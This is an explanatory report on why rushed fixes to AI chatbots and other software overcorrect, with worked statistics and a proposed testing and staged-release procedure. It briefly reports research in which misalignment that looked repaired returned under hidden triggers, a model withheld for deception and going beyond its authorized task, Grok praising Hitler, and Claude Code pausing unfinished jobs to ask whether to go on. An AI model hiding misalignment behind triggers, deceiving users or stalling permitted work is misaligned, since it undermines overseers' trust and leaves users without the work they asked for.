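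Repairs for emergent misalignment have a similar weakness. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three: mixing harmless examples into the bad training data, training the model afterward on good answers, and using training prompts meant to stop the bad behavior from spreading. All three could appear to work in standard tests, but when a conversation contained certain triggers, the misalignment returned as broadly as in unrepaired models. The researchers found that such triggers can be hard to predict, so a test suite can easily omit them.

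A repair based on one model can make another worse. Li and colleagues trained a model on bad medical advice, and it gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. When they removed a pattern in its internal activity associated with those answers, the rate fell to 1.3 percent. They then went back to the unrepaired medical-advice model and removed a different pattern, which they had identified in a version trained on insecure code, and the rate rose from 4.5 to 15.3 percent.

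## What does pressure from a leader add?

OpenAI and Anthropic both released faulty updates without any known complaint from a leader, but pressure from a leader may still make such failures more likely or more damaging. There are good theoretical reasons to expect this and a fair amount of research on deadlines, but very little research on pressure from bosses.

### The complaint usually starts with an extreme case

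A leader calls in the engineers after an unusually bad result, such as the worst answer or the least popular post. Such results are usually partly due to bad luck, so the next one will tend to be closer to the average even if the engineers change nothing. This is called regression to the mean.

Suppose the firm's shopping assistant recommends the rival's headphones in one conversation out of five, and the chief executive gets one of those conversations. If the engineers do nothing, the chief executive's second try still has an 80 percent chance of looking fine. An edit that stops the assistant from discussing other makers' phones, but doesn't change how often it recommends the rival's headphones, would therefore have the same chance of passing the chief executive's test.

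Regression to the mean also affects how much of a gap the engineers should close. Suppose an owner's posts average 20 million views and one gets 9 million, a shortfall of 11 million. If 30 percent of a shortfall typically carries over to the next post, the engineers should expect that post to fall short by 3.3 million. A boost worth 11 million views would overshoot by 7.7 million on average.

Views of Musk's posts varied a great deal. Platformer reported that the post after his picture with 118.4 million views got 49.9 million, although the boost was presumably about the same for both. But he was complaining about weeks of posts, so bad luck with a single post can't fully explain his complaint.

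### What happens when people correct for luck

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who advised manufacturers on quality, devised an experiment to show what happens when people react to chance results. As the Deming Institute describes it, someone drops a marble through a funnel onto a sheet of paper marked with a target. The marble rolls a little, so it stops in a different place each time.

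Leaving the funnel alone works better than the obvious correction, which is to move it after each drop to offset the last miss. For example, if the marble stops three centimeters to the right of the target, the person moves the funnel three centimeters to the left. Pyzdek explains in *Tampering effects and diagnosis* that these adjustments double the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Deming called such needless adjustments tampering.

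To see where the doubling comes from, let *a* be the spot the funnel points at, measured from the target, and let *e* be the marble's random roll, which averages zero and has a variance of 1. The marble stops at *a* + *e*. If the person corrects a fraction *k* of each error, the next aim is

a′ = a − k(a + e) = (1 − k)a − ke

After many drops, the variance of the aim settles at some value V. The present aim depends only on earlier rolls and not on the present one, so the variances of the two terms add up:

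V = (1 − k)²V + k²

Solving this gives V = k / (2 − k). The marble's own roll adds another 1, so the variance of the place where it stops is

V + 1 = 2 / (2 − k)

| Fraction of each error corrected (k) | Variance, compared with leaving the funnel alone | Typical miss (the square root) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.11 times | 1.05 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 1.41 times |
| 1.5 | 4 times | 2 times |

At *k* = 2 or more the variance never settles and keeps growing.

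A leader's complaint makes overcorrection worse in two ways. First, an executive who wants the problem gone by tonight is asking for a correction of at least the full error, so *k* is 1 or higher. Second, a leader mostly reacts to large misses, whereas the person with the funnel corrects every miss. If a marble misses by two standard deviations by chance and someone corrects the whole miss, the funnel then points two standard deviations to the other side. The average squared miss is 1 + 2² = 5 until somebody moves the funnel back.

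Another of Deming's rules produces even worse results. The person ignores the funnel's previous position and moves it to the opposite side of the target from where the last marble landed, at the same distance. Pyzdek calls the result "a wildly oscillating system", with a variance that increases without bound. Engineers can make the same mistake by replacing a colleague's patch with one sized to the latest complaint, without checking what the old patch did.

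In the Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)*, volunteers used a catapult to try to hit a distance of 80 inches, and their shots varied most when they could adjust the catapult as they saw fit. Another paper, *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation*, attributes most tampering to managers who judge a process by its results. Deming based that opinion on long experience, not on a count of cases.

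Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected that the funnel is a poor model of many real processes. He pointed out that active control had worked very well for decades in industries that run continuously. The funnel experiment assumes that the original aim was right and that all the errors are random. If the funnel is pointed in the wrong direction, someone should move it.

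If the funnel points a distance D from the target and nobody touches it, the average squared miss is D² + 1. Repeated corrections eventually remove D and leave an average squared miss of 2 / (2 − *k*), so they help when D² is greater than *k* / (2 − *k*). D has to be larger than the marble's ordinary spread for full corrections (*k* = 1) to help, but only larger than a third of that spread when *k* = 0.2. Gentle corrections are therefore worthwhile for much smaller faults, but they take longer, and an impatient leader may not accept that.

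### Why late information makes strong corrections overshoot

Even without any luck involved, engineers can overshoot if they act on old information. Suppose a lasting error of 100 appears, and the engineers make a correction at every step. Their figures are always one step out of date, so each correction is *k* times the previous error instead of the present one:

next error = present error − k × previous error

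| Step | k = 0.2 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 50 | 0 | −20 |
| 3 | 60 | 0 | −100 | −140 |
| 4 | 44 | −25 | −100 | −116 |
| 5 | 32 | −25 | 0 | 52 |
| 6 | 23 | −13 | 100 | 191 |
| 7 | 17 | 0 | 100 | 129 |
| 8 | 12 | 6 | 0 | −101 |

With *k* = 0.2 the error shrinks steadily. With *k* = 0.5 it overshoots and then dies away, with *k* = 1 it swings back and forth forever, and with *k* = 1.2 the swings grow.

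The error's behavior changes at *k* = 1/4 and *k* = 1. For the error to shrink steadily, each error must eventually be a fixed fraction *r* of the one before, which requires r² = r − k, or k = r(1 − r). Since r(1 − r) is never more than 1/4, any larger *k* makes the error cross zero. The size of the swings then changes by a factor of √k per step, so they shrink if *k* is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

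If the engineers had up-to-date figures, *k* = 1 would remove the error in one step, and the error would eventually die away for any *k* below 2. A one-step delay halves that range.

Information about live AI systems often arrives late. A post gathers views over hours or days, and Anthropic needed more than a week to trace the bug that made Claude Code forgetful. If a metric takes a day to reflect a correction, a leader who checks it every hour will see no improvement and ask for further correction before the first has taken full effect.

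This may be part of what happened to Grok in July 2025, when its political answers swung back and forth within days. But xAI could also have changed its mind about what it wanted. Nobody outside the company knows what its engineers were measuring, so the table shows only that such swings can happen without incompetence or bad faith.

### How often are fixes themselves faulty?

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, by Yin, Yuan and colleagues, examined bug fixes in Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. At least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of the sampled fixes for bugs in released versions were wrong and had affected users. Among fixes for bugs in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, 39 percent were wrong. Developers who had never worked on the relevant files wrote 27 percent of the incorrect fixes.

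*Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post on that study, summarizes the main reasons for incorrect fixes. Developers under tight deadlines don't have time to think about side effects, and testers don't have time to look for them. Testers also focus on proving that the fix works. A night-long emergency like Twitter's has all of these problems if some of the engineers are new to the code.

Other counts are lower. Li and Paxson (2017) studied more than 4,000 security fixes in 682 open-source projects for *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*. According to Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, they estimated that about 7 percent of the fixes were incomplete and 5 percent broke something.

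Beale's own study counts how often developers of Linux's core had to repair an earlier change. Among changes made since 2021, fixes needed an average of 0.077 later repairs within two years, compared with 0.124 for ordinary changes, but fixes were also much smaller, with a median of 6 lines against 15. Among changes of the same size, up to 320 lines, fixes needed 1.1 to 1.5 times as many later repairs as ordinary changes. Size mattered much more. Fixes of 41 to 80 lines averaged 0.226 later repairs, about ten times the 0.023 for fixes of one or two lines.

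The rates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Yin and colleagues judged samples of fixes for bugs that had reached users, while Beale counted every later change that a developer had labeled as a repair. These studies show that repairs often go wrong, but none compares urgent fixes with unhurried ones, so they don't show that hurry raises the rate. They also cover ordinary software, and the rate may well be higher for a learned system, where one line of a prompt can affect every conversation.

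Research on urgent fixes is scarce. Hanna, Zamorano López and colleagues (2026), in *Hot Fixing in the Wild*, searched a dataset covering more than 61,000 code repositories. They used three small language models to pick out bug reports that sounded critical, then kept the cases in which a developer proposed a fix within 12 hours and the matter was closed within another 24. This left 37 to 270 fixes, depending on the model.

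Developers seem to have tested these hot fixes less than regular fixes and approved them more readily. Only 30 to 50 percent of the hot fixes included changes to test files, compared with about 54 percent of regular fixes. Projects accepted 59 to 70 percent of the hot fixes, compared with about 45 percent of regular fixes.

But the samples are small, and the models' choices agreed poorly with the researchers' judgment (0.37, where 1 would be full agreement). The method may also have produced part of the result, because a fix that a project handles within a day is likely to be small and simple, and so may not need new tests. The study did not check whether the hot fixes later proved faulty.

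An organization can apparently treat a problem as important without demanding a quick fix. In *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution*, Pope and Sillito (2026) compared changes that engineers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, made in response to incidents with a sample of other changes from the same ten years. The responses to incidents had high priority, but their median completion time was more than twice as long, partly because they required investigation. Many of them were not hotfixes in the strict sense, because they were meant to prevent the next incident rather than stop the current one.

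### What deadlines do to testing and honesty

The best evidence that pressure lowers quality comes from research on deadlines in general. In *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues selected 102 papers from 5,414 sources. Among the studies that measured results through company data or experiments, nine found lower quality under time pressure and three found the opposite. Most also found that people worked more efficiently, at least in the short run.

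Some of these twelve results are weak. In two of the nine supporting findings and two of the three contrary ones, the difference was small enough to be chance. Kuutila and colleagues also warn that researchers who find no effect may have more trouble publishing. Most of the experiments used students.

Individual studies suggest how time pressure lowers quality. In a survey of 226 people about reviewing software, time pressure was the most common obstacle, named 75 percent of the time. At one telecom company, time pressure was the root cause of 40 percent of defects, including 70 percent of faulty algorithms but only 17 percent of missing or wrong features. This is relevant to Twitter and Grok because engineers who work on a feed's ranking are changing an algorithm, where a mistake is harder to see than a missing feature.

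In an experiment on manual testing, testers under time pressure each found fewer defects, but more per hour. The researchers calculated that several hurried testers working independently could find 71 percent more defects for the same total effort. A rushed check by several people may therefore be very useful, if somebody asks for it.

Pressure also affects what people are willing to say. Kuutila and colleagues describe a study in which Perlow and colleagues observed one company for 19 months. Fast decisions helped the company grow at first, but a false sense of emergency took hold, and its decision-makers began to ignore valid objections because they valued speed over correctness. But in an experiment by Park and colleagues, people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news and felt more personally responsible for doing so.

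*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) may help to explain why the results conflict. The study tested a theory about when developers admit that a deadline is impossible and when they secretly cut corners to meet it. Students worked in pairs, and in each round each student had some chance of getting an impossible deadline. Both students knew that chance, but neither knew what deadline the other had.

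A student who admitted being late while the other was on time lost 4 points for looking bad. If one student took a hidden shortcut, both lost 2 points for poor quality, and if both took shortcuts, each lost 3.

Suppose a student has an impossible deadline and believes that the other student would admit to having one. The student loses 2 points by taking a shortcut, or 4 points by being honest if the other student is on time. If 40 percent of deadlines are impossible, there is a 60 percent chance that the other student is on time, so an honest student loses 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points on average, which is more than the shortcut loses. If 90 percent are impossible, an honest student loses only 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points on average, because nearly everyone is late.

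| Chance of an impossible deadline | Shortcuts, first experiment (48 students choosing between options) | Shortcuts, second experiment (124 students doing small programming tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 75% | 57.5% |
| 50% | not tested | 45% |
| 60% | 42% | not tested |
| 70% | not tested | 37% |
| 75% | 44% | not tested |
| 90% | 21% | 40% |

The percentages are shares of the rounds with an impossible deadline. As the theory predicts, students hid their shortcuts most often when such deadlines were occasional. A sudden demand from a leader resembles this, since an engineer who says "this can't be done safely by tonight" stands out from colleagues who say nothing. The effect was much weaker in the second experiment, and one test of its trend, which treated each pair as a unit, could not rule out chance.

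These studies vary the deadline but not the rank of the person who sets it. Basten and colleagues set the penalty for looking bad, and no student could lose a job. The best evidence on deference to a powerful person therefore still comes from the cases, above all Twitter, where Musk's deputies threatened to fire the whole engineering team a few days after he had fired an engineer for an unwelcome explanation. This evidence is vivid but has no comparison group.

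### When nobody gives an order

Staff may also overcorrect when they have to guess what a leader wants. Doing too much usually seems safer to them, because the leader will notice if the fault comes back but may never notice a side effect.

Suppose, for example, that an engineer has to choose a ranking multiplier and believes the right value is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 10. If errors in either direction are equally bad, the best choice is the middle, 5.5. But if each point too low is nine times as bad for the engineer personally as each point too high, the best choice is 9.1. At that setting, there is a 10 percent chance that the multiplier is still too low and a 90 percent chance that it is too high. Raising it slightly is nine times as likely to hurt the engineer as to help, but the help would be nine times as large, so the expected gain and loss are equal.

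The engineer in this example is acting rationally, and nobody told them to overdo the fix. A vague complaint makes the overcorrection worse because it widens the range of possible answers. If the right multiplier could be anywhere between 1 and 100, an engineer using the same reasoning would choose about 90.

Real examples of engineers guessing what a leader wants are hard to prove, since a guess leaves no record. The Grok edit of February 2025, which xAI blamed on a new employee, is a possible case. Former xAI staff later described a culture in which such guesses would make sense. The Decoder quotes the remark, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." The remark describes keeping quiet and obeying, which is not quite the same as acting without an order, and former employees may remember the company at its worst.

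### When the leader is right

Leaders sometimes notice real faults. After Musk complained, Twitter's engineers found signs that his posts were appearing less often than they should. They might never have looked if he hadn't complained. An executive who uses the product every day can notice a problem that no test measures, much as OpenAI's expert testers sensed that the flattering model was slightly off. Outside pressure can also force a company to act, as it may have when xAI restricted Grok's image tool.

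Speed can also prevent harm. Suppose a fault hurts 1,000 people an hour. The engineers can release a fix after 2 hours, with a 20 percent chance that it fails and they need another 10 hours, or they can test it first and release it after 12 hours, with a 2 percent chance of the same failure. On average, the quick fix leads to 2,000 + 0.2 × 10,000 = 4,000 people hurt, and the slow one to 12,000 + 0.02 × 10,000 = 12,200. The quick fix is better unless each failure would hurt more than about 45,000 additional people.

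Whether engineers should act immediately depends mostly on how much harm each hour of waiting does. An owner's disappointing view count hurts almost nobody, so Twitter could have waited a week. Waiting would have done more harm when Grok praised Hitler, and xAI was right to switch off the public bot before it understood the cause.

In *HotBugs.jar*, a collection of 679 confirmed hot fixes from ten open-source projects, Hanna, Sarro and colleagues (2025) argue that a patch which only relieves the symptoms can be useful while engineers look for a lasting repair. Some organizations also seem to work fast by habit. In *Behind the Hot Fix* (Hanna, Elliman and colleagues, 2025), employees of the software firm Zühlke reported that urgent fixes took them hours on average, compared with days at other companies. The study attributes this to how the firm normally works. These times are self-reported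 estimates, and a fix made quickly may still be a poor one.

### How strong is the case against pressure?

The public record makes pressure look more dangerous than it is, because failures are more likely to be reported than successes. Suppose leaders' complaints lead to 1,000 rushed fixes in a year, and 50 of them are overcorrections. If reporters hear about 20 of the 50 failures and 2 of the 950 successes, 20 of the 22 cases they write about, or 91 percent, will be failures, although only 5 percent of all the fixes failed.

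Fame adds a second bias, because newspapers are more likely to cover a faulty update that embarrasses Elon Musk than one requested by an unknown product manager. So even if leaders' complaints caused no extra failures, the failures we read about would involve leaders unusually often. Counting more of the famous cases can't correct for this.

The projects in the research on deadlines weren't chosen for having failed spectacularly, and that research gives reasonably good support to the claim that time pressure lowers quality, with plenty of exceptions. The calculations show that large corrections overshoot when results are noisy or late, but nobody has measured how noisy or late they were at Twitter or xAI. A leader's displeasure plausibly adds something beyond the pressure of an ordinary deadline, but this is largely untested.

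The claim that pressure from a leader caused the overcorrection is fairly strong for Twitter, because employees described the pressure themselves. It is weaker for Grok's July 2025 edit, because outsiders know nothing about how the engineers felt or what they skipped.

A large company could test the general claim with its own records. It would compare the number of regressions that followed changes a leader asked for with the number that followed other urgent changes of about the same size to the same part of the system. If the leaders' changes caused no more regressions than the others, the deadline is the problem, and it matters little who set it.

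## How should an urgent fix be tested and released?

Engineers can agree in advance on what has to happen before a leader's complaint leads to a change. A sensible procedure has seven steps, most of which some company or regulator already uses in some form. Nobody has tested the whole sequence on leaders' complaints, so the case for it rests mainly on past failures that it would probably have caught.

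A good worked example is Musk's complaint in June 2025 that Grok was repeating the media's views when it called the right more violent than the left.

### Rate the urgency by the harm

The engineers first estimate how many people the fault hurts per hour, how badly, and whether anyone can repair the damage later. This estimate shouldn't depend on the rank of the person complaining. Whoever receives the complaint can help by passing it on without saying who made it. This won't work when an owner complains in public, but it could work for an executive's private message.

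Under ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services, an emergency change is one that has to go in as soon as possible, for example to end an outage or close a security hole. Under its guidance, engineers should test an emergency change like any other as far as they can. They sometimes have to test less, but an emergency isn't a reason to skip testing altogether. They may leave some of the documentation until afterward.

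Musk's complaint was not an emergency, because Grok's answer was accurate and nobody would have been harmed if xAI had taken two weeks to respond.

### Reproduce the fault and count it

Next, the engineers ask the system the same question many times, in several wordings, and record how often the fault appears. Without this count they can't tell whether a fix has worked. If the shopping assistant recommends the rival's headphones in one conversation out of five, a useless fix has an 80 percent chance of passing one try but only a 4 percent chance of passing 14 in a row. If the fault appears in one conversation out of a hundred, they need about 300 tries in a row without the fault for similar confidence.

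Some faults are hard to reproduce. When users complained about Claude Code in spring 2026, Anthropic's tests and its staff's own use of the tool did not show the problems at first. Anthropic said that specific, reproducible examples from users made it possible to find them. Engineers should therefore ask a leader for the exact conversation, because a description may leave out what caused the fault.

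If engineers had compared Grok's answer with the research, they would have found no error to correct and might have stopped there. But they might also have found a smaller fault. Suppose 60 out of 100 answers cite only news articles and never name the count of attacks those articles rely on. Musk's complaint about the media would then be partly fair, and xAI could fix the citations without changing Grok's conclusion.

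### Write down what should change and what must not

Before making the change, the engineers write down what they expect it to do, what has to stay the same, and which results would stop the release. If they wait until they have seen the results, they will be tempted to explain away the bad ones. For Grok, the record might look like this:

| | Grok's answers on political violence |
|---|---|
| Expected effect | At least 90 of 100 answers name a count of attacks, the years it covers and what it includes |
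| Must not change | The conclusion that the research supports; answers to the 40 other questions in the New York Times's test; refusals to write hate speech |
| Stop the release if | Any answer contradicts the research, or the other answers change more than they do between two runs of the old prompt |

xAI's edit of July 6 would have failed because it made Grok say that the left had been more violent.

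The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews written plans of this kind for medical devices. The maker of software that looks for signs of a stroke on brain scans, for example, normally needs a new review before making a significant change. Since December 2022, US law has let the maker submit a "predetermined change control plan" instead. Under guidance that the FDA finalized for AI devices in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can release a change without another submission, as long as the change follows the plan and passes its tests.

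Preparing such a plan is slow, but later changes can be fast because the maker has already decided how to test them. An AI company could do the same for common complaints, for example by agreeing on the tests for a change in a chatbot's tone before any executive is angry about the tone. However, a plan can't cover a fault nobody foresaw.

### Choose the smallest reversible change

The smallest change is the one that affects the fewest conversations, even if it takes more words. xAI's instruction to assume that the media are biased was only one line, but it could affect answers on any subject in the news. A narrower line would tell Grok to say which count it relies on when it compares political violence by different groups. The engineers would still have to test unrelated subjects, because in May 2025 a line about South Africa affected replies about baseball.

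Even a sensible instruction can be too broad. In Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Cat Wu of Anthropic said that some lines in Claude Code's prompt were right about 90 percent of the time. One told the model always to verify changes to the part of a program that users see, which wastes time when someone only wants to replace one phrase with another. The team narrowed the line to larger changes, but Wu still wasn't satisfied because the model has to infer what counts as large. Wu advises imagining how a well-intentioned person could misread an instruction.

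Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar added that prohibitions affect Claude very strongly and confuse it when they conflict with what the user asks for. The shopping assistant's instruction never to mention other brands had this problem. The engineers could have told the assistant to recommend the firm's own products and to answer questions about whether those products work with other makers' devices.

A change should also apply only to the model that needs it. After Claude Code's word limit hurt older models as well as the new one, Anthropic added guidance for restricting such changes to the intended model. By July 2026, it was using different prompts for different models.

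### Run all the tests

In response to that failure, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue its ablations. Checking one new line takes much less work than checking a whole prompt. A prompt of 21 lines contains 210 pairs of lines that might interact badly, but only 20 of them include the new line.

A broad suite also produces false alarms. Suppose each of the Times's 41 political questions has a 5 percent chance of seeming to change when nothing has. On average, about two will produce false alarms, and there is an 88 percent chance of at least one. Even in a hurry, engineers should rerun the flagged questions with fresh answers rather than ignore the alarms. A real change will usually show up again, but a false alarm has only a 5 percent chance of doing so.

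Tests can't catch a problem nobody has thought of, so people also need to talk to the system. OpenAI released its flattering model in April 2025 even though some expert testers were uneasy about it. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for deception and hallucination (stating invented things as fact), but it used those tests more to track progress than to block launches.

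In May 2025 OpenAI announced several remedies:

- It would explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch, and treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking it.
- It would block a launch on the strength of testers' impressions even when trial users liked the model, and give hands-on testing more weight in general.
- It would add tests for flattery to its release process.
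- For some updates, it would add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try the model first.

If testers' impressions can block a launch, they will sometimes block a good update. A quick blind comparison can help. Suppose a tester reads 20 pairs of answers, one from the old version and one from the new, without knowing which is which, and judges the new one worse in 15 pairs. If the versions were equally good, the new one would be judged worse in 15 or more pairs only about 2 percent of the time. A tester could do this within an hour or two, and an impatient executive would find the result harder to dismiss than a vague feeling.

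### Release it in stages

Google's reliability engineers have estimated that roughly 70 percent of outages come from changes to a live system. The changes include updates to settings and data files, which companies often release to everyone at once.

Cloudflare had two such failures in late 2025. On November 18, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used by its bot detector. The network sent the file to all its machines within minutes, and software that couldn't handle its size crashed, disrupting many websites for about three hours. An outage on December 5 followed a settings change and spread in a similar way. A staged rollout would probably have confined both failures to a small part of the network.

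With a chatbot, the engineers have to decide how many conversations the first stage needs. If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For this to reach 95 percent,

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

A failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations therefore takes about 30,000 conversations to find, and only if someone is looking for it.

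| Failure rate | Who is looking | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Reviewers who catch every case | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Reviewers who catch every case | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Reviewers who catch every case | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Reviewers who catch half the cases | 60,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Reviewers who check one conversation in 100 | 3 million |

If the failure sometimes happened before the change, the trial has to be larger. Suppose the old rate was 1 in 10,000 and the engineers want to know whether the change has doubled it. In 100,000 conversations they would expect 10 failures at the old rate and 20 at the new one. If they stop the release at 16 or more, they will catch a doubling about 84 percent of the time and stop a harmless change about 5 percent of the time.

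A popular service can collect this many conversations quickly. Even if each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had only one conversation a week, a trial on 1 percent of the traffic would reach 30,000 in about an hour. Reviewing them all at 30 seconds each would take one person 250 hours. If a program picks out the most suspicious 1 percent, a person can read those in two and a half hours, but the program will miss some failures, so the trial has to be larger to compensate.

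A large trial can still be too short. Claude Code's forgetfulness in March 2026 appeared only after a user had left a session idle for more than an hour, so a one-hour trial would have missed it however many people took part. The soak period has to be longer than the fault takes to develop. The calculation also assumes that the trial has the same mix of conversations as ordinary use. Thirty thousand conversations from a quiet afternoon on X might not include any threads like the ones in which Grok praised Hitler, so xAI's engineers would also need to replay some hostile threads.

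Who tests the fix also matters. According to Willison, Anthropic releases new Claude Code features to its own employees first and drops the ones they don't keep using. But many employees had been using a different version from customers, and after the spring failures the company promised to have more of them use the exact public version. Employees and volunteers are still not typical users, so a trial on a random sample of customers should follow.

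Finally, engineers need to monitor the system's behavior, because users may not notice a fault. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a commenter who said that a drop in quality is obvious to someone using the tool directly, but can stay hidden in automated work until three tasks later. It also describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem first toward editing first. Engineers could track this kind of shift during a soak period instead of waiting for complaints.

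### Give the fix an expiry date

An urgent fix can easily stay in place after the fault is gone. The engineers who wrote it move on, and their successors leave it alone because they don't know what would happen without it. Each fix should therefore have a date on which the engineers test the system without it and delete it unless they still need it.

Prompt instructions added as urgent fixes can become unnecessary when the model changes. Claude Code's system prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169 when Anthropic released version 2.0 with a new model in September 2025. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) suggests that the company dropped some "hot-fix" instructions because the new model no longer needed them.

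Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company later made a much larger cut, removing over 80 percent of the prompt for its newest models with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Some of the deleted rules had protected users from older models' mistakes. One rule was to write no comments (notes that explain code to human readers) by default, because older models often wrote incorrect ones. By 2026 this rule conflicted with other instructions and with users' preferences. Anthropic replaced it with an instruction to match the style of the surrounding code.

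This is good evidence that protective instructions can stop being useful, but weaker evidence that they were doing much damage. Anthropic reported no loss from deleting them, which doesn't show that deleting them helped, and coding tests may not detect a change in tone. The older models still use the full prompt, so engineers should review a fix separately for each model.

The expiry date should trigger a test rather than automatic deletion, which could bring the fault back without warning. When engineers delete a fix, they have to remove every copy, or it may come back, as Grok's retired instructions did in July 2025. The launch of a new model is a good time to review a fix. xAI launched Grok 4 three days after its July 6 edit, so its engineers should have retested the edit almost at once.

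### Have OpenAI and Anthropic kept their promises?

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked for without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized task and the other on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI has also described an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

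A model's behavior can now stop a major launch at OpenAI, as the company promised in 2025. But the hardest part of that promise was to act on testers' impressions when the numbers look good, and GPT-6.1 Astra didn't test that because its numbers looked bad. It was also a major new model, which gets more attention than a routine update like the one that went wrong in 2025. A better test would be a minor update that OpenAI held back only because its testers disliked it, but outsiders would probably never hear of one. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave the company credit for the decision but argued that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

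The best evidence about Anthropic comes from Wu and Shihipar's conversation with Willison in July 2026, about three months after the company announced its remedies. They said a designated engineer must approve every change to Claude Code's prompt, and the team runs a set of outside tests and a larger set of its own. Asked whether this made them fully confident that a prompt change was an improvement, Wu answered, "We don't have complete confidence." The team was also turning users' complaints into new tests, such as complaints that the model told them to go to sleep, or finished two parts of a five-part job and asked whether to continue.

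This suggests the practice had lasted at least that long. But it is the staff's own account, and outsiders can't check how often the tests stop a change.

InfoQ also reports that a Reddit user found instructions to be brief in the prompt after Anthropic said its original repair had removed them. But the phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", differ from the word limits in Anthropic's announcement, so the company may have removed exactly what it said and left similar lines in place. The user's workaround improved the tool's output, which InfoQ takes as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the support is weak because the workaround addressed five problems at once and nobody tested them separately.

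### What if the harm is already under way?

Engineers should contain the harm first and repair the system afterward, because people may get hurt while engineers count faults and wait for a soak period to end. Google teaches its engineers to get the system working as well as it can during a major outage before they look for the cause. For a chatbot, containment may mean limiting who can use it or switching off one feature, as xAI did when it disabled Grok's public replies in July 2025. Containment needs little testing because a bot that is switched off can't produce harmful replies, although people who relied on it lose it for a while.

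OpenAI took a middle course with its flattering model by editing the system prompt first and then replacing the model. The edit was a hotfix, so it carried some risk, but the company needed it for only a day or two.

The repair doesn't have to take weeks. Engineers who already have an automated test suite could plausibly reproduce a common fault, write down what they expect and run the tests in an afternoon. A large service could then start a useful trial that evening. The soak period is harder to shorten, but the harm is already contained by then, so waiting does much less damage.

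Sometimes containment isn't possible, such as when attackers are exploiting a security hole in software that has to stay online. Engineers may then have to release a fix after only a few tests and run the rest as soon as it is live. Cloudflare faced such an emergency on December 5, 2025. Its engineers rolled out the main fix in stages but didn't do the same for a side change, which caused an outage. After its own failure, OpenAI concluded that "There’s no such thing as a 'small' launch", but a team in a hurry is most likely to skip the checks on a change that looks trivial.

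## When should a fix be undone, and what makes that hard?

A fix can pass its tests and still do harm once the public starts using it. The engineers then have four options. The shopping assistant's instruction never to mention other brands, for example, stopped it from answering a question about a charger. Its engineers could respond like this:

| Response | What the engineers do | When it makes sense |
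|---|---|---|
| Switch the feature off | Take the assistant off the website | The harm is serious and nobody knows the cause |
| Return to the earlier version | Restore that morning's prompt | The old fault was milder than the new one |
| Patch on top | Keep the instruction and add an exception for questions about compatibility | The earlier version is unacceptable or slow to restore |
| Reduce the change | Rewrite the instruction to cover only recommendations | The complaint was fair, but the fix went too far |

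The best choice here is probably to restore the morning's prompt and test a narrower instruction the next day. Until then, the assistant will recommend the rival's headphones to some customers, and the firm will lose a few sales, but nobody will be harmed. The assistant may also recommend them in front of the chief executive, so engineers under pressure have a reason to patch the instruction instead.

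### Choosing a response

Engineers can switch a feature off without understanding what went wrong, as xAI did with Grok's public replies. This works best for features people can easily do without. Stan (2026) reports in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* that an AI feature in Google Earth lasted a day and an Instagram photo tool lasted a week.

Switching something off can also cause damage. Cloudflare caused its outage in December 2025 by using a kill switch on an internal testing tool. The company followed its written procedure and had used the switch successfully before, but never on the type of rule involved. The outage ended when Cloudflare reversed the change, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)*.

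Google teams normally roll back a suspect release first and investigate afterward, according to Hilton (2017) in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*. The alternative is a quick patch, which a developer may have to write with an anxious manager standing beside the desk. Hilton considers mistakes under such pressure "almost inevitable" and writes that Google has often seen hasty patches fail or make things worse. Hilton describes one company's experience with ordinary software and doesn't count the failures, but the account agrees with the research showing that many bug fixes are faulty.

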